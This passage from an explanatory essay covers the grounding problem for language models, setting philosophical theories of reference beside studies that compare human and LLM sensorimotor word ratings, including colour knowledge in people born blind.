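Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on causal history, but they think that a representation needs more than that. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, yet smoke on its own doesn't represent anything. Nor can smoke be wrong, whereas a representation must be able to misrepresent. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of their paper, gives two conditions for an internal state to refer:

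1. The state carries information about something in the world, through an appropriate causal connection.
2. Evolution, learning or some other process of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions. They respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because they did. A cell that responds when there is no edge has failed at its function, so it misrepresents what is there.

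A language model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to most people who talk about enriched uranium, who know about it only from what others have said or written.

The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If a passage states that water boils at 50 °C, the correct prediction is "50". Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal mainly to fine-tuning, in which people rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness. An internal state that helps the model give 100 °C as the boiling point of water at sea level can then persist because the answer is true. If the same model later gives a false answer, it has failed at something its training selected for.

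In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that prediction alone may sometimes be enough for grounding. Networks that learned to predict moves in board games developed internal states that track the position on the board, and these states affect which moves the networks predict. But most of what people write about a lake doesn't determine the state of the lake the way a list of moves fully determines the position on a board.

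*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, objects that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. According to this argument, the vectors represent only co-occurrence statistics before fine-tuning. If the people who rank the answers all believed that water boils at 100 °C even on a high mountain, training would reward that false answer, just as it would if the model's function were to agree with them.

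Coelho Mollo and Millière have a partial reply. A state can have the function of tracking something even when it is inaccurate, as when prey animals flee from predators that are not there. But real predators determined which of those animals survived. In fine-tuning, every reward depends on the ranker's beliefs, and the boiling point of water matters only if it affects those beliefs.

Twin Earth raises a related problem, because people on both planets in 1750 would have ranked a model's answers identically. Under the theory, the Earth model can still refer to H₂O, but only because the Earth rankers' own beliefs were about H₂O. Selection through human feedback therefore also depends on inherited reference.

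Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention the possibility that a model's states have contents unlike any human concept. A state that is active for "water" might track a feature of the world that is useful for prediction or reward but that people have no word for.

### Whether borrowed meaning is enough

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. In the first, the person interprets texts and can also observe the world directly. In the second, the person writes a prompt and interprets the tokens the model produces, but the model cannot observe the world.

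Write P_human(h) for the claims that an ideally careful person in situation h could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) for the claims that a person would read into the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every claim in the first set is also in the second. Floridi and colleagues call any claim outside the second set a hallucination, even if it happens to be true.

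People in different situations can also write the same prompt. Suppose one person at sea level and another at 3,000 metres on a mountain both ask at what temperature their water will boil. The answers are 100 °C and about 90 °C. To avoid saying anything false to either person, the model may assert only what is true for both, for instance that the boiling point falls with altitude.

This analysis makes a model's dependence on human text precise, but it does not prove that the output has no meaning of its own, because the framework defines the step from tokens to claims as the user's interpretation. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the whole diagram, since they ask only whether a model's states have content. That content could ultimately come from people, just as human speakers borrow the meaning of "uranium" from others.

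The two kinds of borrowing still differ. A person who learns "uranium" from a book already has words such as "metal" and "heavy" from experience, much as Harnad's learner had "horse" and "stripes" before "zebra". A model that learns only from text has to borrow every word. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence differs substantially from the biological case. This difference shows that models get their meanings in an unusual way, but a critic needs a further argument to show that they have none.

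Rhee gives relations among words a larger part in the explanation and objects to picturing reference as a link between one word and one object. When we judge that somebody is referring to Paris, we go by whether they can tell Paris, France from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee calls this pattern of abilities and associations a referential profile. People's dealings with the world leave traces of such profiles in text, and training turns these traces into numerical relations that affect what a model writes. Rhee argues that if models refer at all, they do so only derivatively, through relational structure.

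Rhee's account explains how a model uses "water" appropriately in a sentence about ice or thirst, which a causal chain does not explain. However, the profile of "water" in 1750 was the same on both planets. The causes of the text determine which liquid the word refers to, and the relations help the model use the word correctly.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, rejects all such theories because they only produce more language: "Concepts about grounding are not grounding." This seems to ask too much of a theory. A theory of digestion can be right about how stomachs work without digesting anything. David Lewis made a similar point in his reply to Putnam.

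*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that about half of the language-processing researchers polled in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The survey also describes Ellie Pavlick's view that the question is empirical, and that researchers should study models' representations to see whether they have the structure that grounding would provide. Such studies can test claims about conceptual role, but if Putnam is right, they cannot settle on their own what a model's words refer to, because two models with identical representations could refer to different liquids.

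### What images, sensors and actions would add

A camera could not tell H₂O from XYZ, since the two look alike. But a photograph taken on Earth has H₂O among its causes, so an image gives a model a shorter causal route to water than a sentence does. Whether that matters depends on the theory:

| Position | What images and sensors would add to "water" | What actions would add |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Only more symbols | Nothing, since a robot's computer is still a Chinese room |
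| Harnad | Grounding, if the system learns to identify water | A further test of whether it can deal with water as people do |
| Bender and Koller | Something outside language to connect the word with | Chances to test guesses about what speakers intend |
| Piantadosi and Hill | A richer conceptual role, including how water looks | A richer role again, through experience of having an effect |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Ways to recognise water, which reference may not require | Practical abilities, which reference may not require either |
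| Coelho Mollo and Millière | More information, but no reference unless training selects for it | Reference, if training selects states because they make actions succeed |

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A model could learn from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds of a person's experience. Its representation of "water" would be linked to the look and sound of water and to the movements of swimming. Yet the model would learn only from records of people's contact with the world, as a language model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that even perfect sensorimotor grounding would not guarantee reference, although the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

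For the same reason, they do not think a language model gains any new power to refer when engineers connect it to a robot and use it to translate spoken requests into commands. They are more interested in recent robots such as those running Google's Gemini Robotics models, whose training combines images, language, the positions of the robot's joints, and actions. If such a robot learned to pour water, training could select an internal state because it helped the robot fill a glass without spilling. Success would then depend on what the water did, not on what a human ranker believed about it.

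## What text alone recovers of perceptual meaning

A model that has learned only from text has never seen or felt water, but it has processed many descriptions by people who have. Researchers can estimate how much of what people know through their senses a model can recover from their writing by asking people and models the same questions about words and comparing the answers. This comparison does not address what "water" refers to.

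Many of these studies use the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, for which 3,500 people rated 39,707 English words on a scale from 0 to 5. Some rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses: touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and interoception (sensations from inside the body, such as hunger). Others rated how strongly they experience it through actions with the hand or arm, foot or leg, mouth or throat, rest of the head, and torso.

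### Two ways to compare ratings

The simpler method takes one dimension at a time, such as smell, and calculates the rank correlation between people's ratings and the model's.

The other method compares distances, as Cowley and colleagues did for water words and temperatures inside a single model. Here the researcher represents each word as a list of its ratings, then correlates the distances between words in people's ratings with the distances in the model's ratings.

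The two methods can give different results. Take these invented ratings for smell:

| | clock | paper | coffee | Distance, clock to paper | Distance, paper to coffee | Distance, clock to coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Model | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The rank correlation of the ratings is 1, because people and the model order the words the same way, from clock to coffee. The rank correlation of the distances is 0.5, because people's ratings put paper closer to clock and the model's put it closer to coffee. Real studies combine several dimensions in each distance.

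### Sensory information in static word vectors

Even static vectors contain some of this information. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, used word2vec and GloVe vectors to predict the Lancaster ratings of words held back from training. One of their methods averages the ratings of the five words with the most similar vectors. With word2vec, its typical error was about 0.6 points on the scale from 0 to 5, compared with about 0.8 when every word was given the average rating.

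The errors were smallest for taste and smell, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that text captures these senses well. However, most words have ratings below 1 on both, as Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, so a program that always guesses a low number will rarely be far wrong.

In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) looked for more specific knowledge. People consider dolphins and alligators similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are, and a single cosine similarity cannot express both judgments. To score animals for size, Grand and colleagues took the dot product of each animal's vector with the direction from "small" to "big". Kozlowski and colleagues later used much the same method on the input tables of language models.

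Suppose that small = (0, 1), big = (2, 1), safe = (1, 0) and dangerous = (1, 2). The direction for size is then (2, 0) and the direction for danger is (0, 2):

| Animal | Invented vector | Size score | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| dolphin | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| alligator | (3, 4) | 6 | 8 |

Grand and colleagues used three words for each end of a scale and averaged the nine differences between their vectors. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or sports by danger, and asked 25 people to rate the items in each. The median correlation between the scores and people's ratings was 0.47, compared with 0.76 between one person's ratings and the average of the others.

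Correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. Words for both ends of each scale were necessary. The median correlation fell to 0.18 with only the words for "big" and its equivalents on other scales, and to 0 with only the words for the opposite end.

The successful combinations included mythological creatures rated by size. Nobody has seen a dragon, so people's ratings in that category must come from stories and pictures. A model can therefore agree with people even when they didn't learn what they are rating by perceiving it.

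### Ratings by language models

The most detailed comparison with language models is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini each rate about 4,442 words four times. They compared the models' ratings with the Lancaster ratings for the senses and bodily actions, and with the Glasgow Norms, a set of ratings by 829 people, for seven other dimensions.

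The models at first replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing. The answers therefore reflect what the models had learned about people.

On most of the seven Glasgow dimensions, the correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was above 0.5. For how good or bad a thing is, GPT-4's correlation was 0.93. Correlations were significantly lower for the senses and bodily actions, though GPT-4's were still 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm.

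For each model on each dimension, Xu, Peng and colleagues also checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The last column of the table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Domain | Dimensions | No evidence of lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | Good or bad, feeling of control, excitement, size, gender, concreteness, ease of imagining | 16 of 28 |
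| Sensory | The six Lancaster senses | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | The five Lancaster body parts | 2 of 20 |

All the successes in the last two rows were GPT-4's.

The comparison of distances gave a less regular pattern. For the two OpenAI models, similarity to people was about 0.21 lower on actions than on the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but only about 0.02 lower on the senses. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both.

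Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the results on actions. People may describe their movements less often than what they see or hear, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

These models date from 2023 and are several generations old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) ran a similar test on 21 newer models. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, five of them sensory and one about self-motion. The table shows how closely some of these models' ratings correlate with people's. The ratings of two independent groups of people would correlate at about 0.87, averaged over the 14 dimensions.

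| Model | Senses | Self-motion | All 14 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The weakness on the senses has therefore largely disappeared in the best models. Size mattered a great deal. The sensory correlation for Google's Gemma 3 rose from −0.09 with 4 billion parameters to 0.70 with 27 billion. The first three models in the table also learned from images, so their results do not show what text alone can do. But Qwen3 8B, which learned only from text, reached 0.81.

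The models are still weak on movement, and larger models were not consistently better at it. This result comes from a single question about self-motion, so it does not show whether the models have more trouble with, for example, walking than gripping.

### Whether images help

Xu, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM to estimate the effect of training on images. GPT-4 and Gemini learned from both images and text, while the older models learned from text only. If images help, the newer models should improve most on dimensions connected with sight. In people's ratings, ease of imagining correlates strongly with sight (0.69) but hardly at all with taste (0.01).

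GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 followed this pattern closely. How strongly a dimension was connected with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in these gains, and touch improved along with sight. For Gemini's gains over PaLM, it accounted for 26%. But the models in each pair differ in many ways besides training on images, and the companies have not published enough about their training to separate the causes.

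The two Qwen models in the table are more closely matched, and the text-only one did much better overall. A smaller pair, with 4 billion parameters each, gave the same result. Chlapanis and colleagues caution that these pairs may also differ in their training data and methods. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, but Wu and colleagues found that its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Learning from images may still help in some cases, but it doesn't guarantee human-like ratings.

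### Concepts from definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined a model's internal vectors rather than the ratings it writes when asked. They used LLaMA3-70B, which had learned only to predict the next token of text, with no later training on human feedback.

The researchers gave the model definitions paired with the right words, followed by a new definition such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, it produced the expected word 89% of the time. The researchers took the vector the model computed from the definition, just before producing the word, as its representation of the concept. Using definitions avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat".

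These vectors matched people's judgements much better than static ones did. On Grand and colleagues' 52 combinations, their median rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. Grand and colleagues' figure of 0.47 is an ordinary correlation, so the two are not exactly comparable. On a standard test of word similarity, the vectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.46 for fastText.

Another test used judgements by people who had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's vectors led to the same choice 52% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time, and disagreement among people limited the possible score to about 68%. Errors were most common when people seemed to have relied on colour or texture.

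The researchers then tried to reconstruct the dimensions behind people's choices from the model's vectors. The largest gap was in colour, followed by texture and shape. The vectors could also predict some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures. But in the brain areas that process an image first, vectors derived from people's similarity judgements explained more of this activity than the model's did.

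Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction without grounding. This does not really contradict Xu, Peng and colleagues, because most of the 17 features in the 52 combinations were ones people often discuss, such as danger, wealth or intelligence. Both studies found that text supplies general knowledge about things more easily than details of how they look or how people handle them.

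### Colour knowledge in people born blind

People blind from birth provide a human comparison, since they too must learn about colour without seeing it. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours can be arranged in a circle. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), a study at Johns Hopkins University found that they also understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour.

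Text contains some perceptual structure. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Mostafa Abdou and others recovered aspects of the perceptual arrangement of colours from language models trained only on text. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) note in *Learning about color from language* that many people born blind also associate red with heat and blue with cold. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan found such associations in word statistics.

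Knowing which colour a particular thing has is another matter. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and colour. They then measured how often each group of participants put each pair of animals together, and correlated the results:

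| Sorting by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How consistently sighted people described the piles |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

(The last column is an index that is higher when people use fewer different words and agree on them.)

Blind participants did worst on colour, although sighted people found it easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that they instead mostly infer appearance from what kind of animal something is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black. The blind participants' colour groups partly followed biological kinds, whereas sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together because they are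 all white.

Even when a perceptual property is easy to describe, people can learn it from language only if others mention it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in their reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, that language is a poor source of knowledge about animals' typical colours. Sighted speakers have little reason to tell each other that crows are black, since they already know. This would also help explain why colour was the largest gap in LLaMA3-70B's vectors.

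The comparison between blind people and language models has limits. Blind people can learn shape and texture by touch and can ask questions. Language models have far more text to learn from. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. Even if a model recovers some fact about perception from text, people may never encounter enough language to learn it that way.

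### Listing properties freely

Rating a word for smell is easier in one respect than thinking about it unprompted, because the question already mentions smell. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore also repeated two experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind. In the first, the models gave four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "sympathy", the example in the instructions was "hug, friends, joy, sun". These belong to four different categories:

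- "hug" is something people sense or do
- "friends" is social
- "joy" is an internal state or emotion
- "sun" is a verbal association

For each noun, Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of answers in each of four categories. For each category, they correlated each model's shares with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. The best of the 21 models reached 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the second experiment, which used 235 abstract words and different categories, the best model reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

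The models listed fewer emotions and more verbal associations than people did. Internal states and emotions made up 32.5% of people's answers in the first experiment, but only 8% to 14% of those from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet the models rated words for emotion quite well. On 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models on average reached 78% of the possible agreement when rating and 32% when listing. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in two Gemma models whose activity tracked people's ratings. The models therefore seem to have much of the relevant information but use it differently from people.

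Some of the gap may come from the experiments' methods. People in the first experiment answered in German, while the models received English translations. The second experiment did not have this problem and gave a similar result. A language model also sorted the models' answers into categories, while researchers had sorted the people's. When Chlapanis and colleagues sorted a sample by hand, each category's share changed by only about 2 percentage points, far too little to explain the shortage of emotions.

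Training a model to be an assistant explains part of the difference. With the same prompt, two models scored 0.41 and 0.45 before this training and 0.37 and 0.36 after it. Asking for "the first things an ordinary person would associate" with a word raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34.

Chlapanis and colleagues found that the best model reached 0.53 on concrete words, while people reached 0.92. These results do not fully support their view that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. In *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, Nadler describes a study in which models gave consistent colour associations but often failed when they had to interpret new metaphors or reverse their own associations.

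### Ratings and experience

The Lancaster ratings measure how much people experience a thing through each sense, not what the experience is like. A rose and a daffodil could both get 5 for sight. A model could therefore match every rating for sight without any information about which flower is yellow.

More detailed questions would test more knowledge, but the answers would still be words and numbers that a model might learn from other people's reports. Someone who writes that a cheese smells of old socks has usually smelled both, and a model that learns the comparison from that sentence benefits from the writer's sense of smell. The model's success shows that people put a lot of what they perceive into words, not that language could have acquired this content without anyone perceiving anything.

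Wu and colleagues' main experiment shows that a model's ratings can become much more like people's without the model gaining any sensory or bodily experience. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words and tested it on other words. Its similarity to people in the comparison of distances rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, even though the test words were English. When the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, the model's ratings for bodily actions improved too.

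This extra training consisted entirely of words and numbers, so the model became much better at predicting people's reports without smelling, tasting or touching anything. A low score is also weak evidence that text lacks the relevant information, because GPT-4o-mini may already have learned much of it from text and needed the examples only to apply it to a rating scale.
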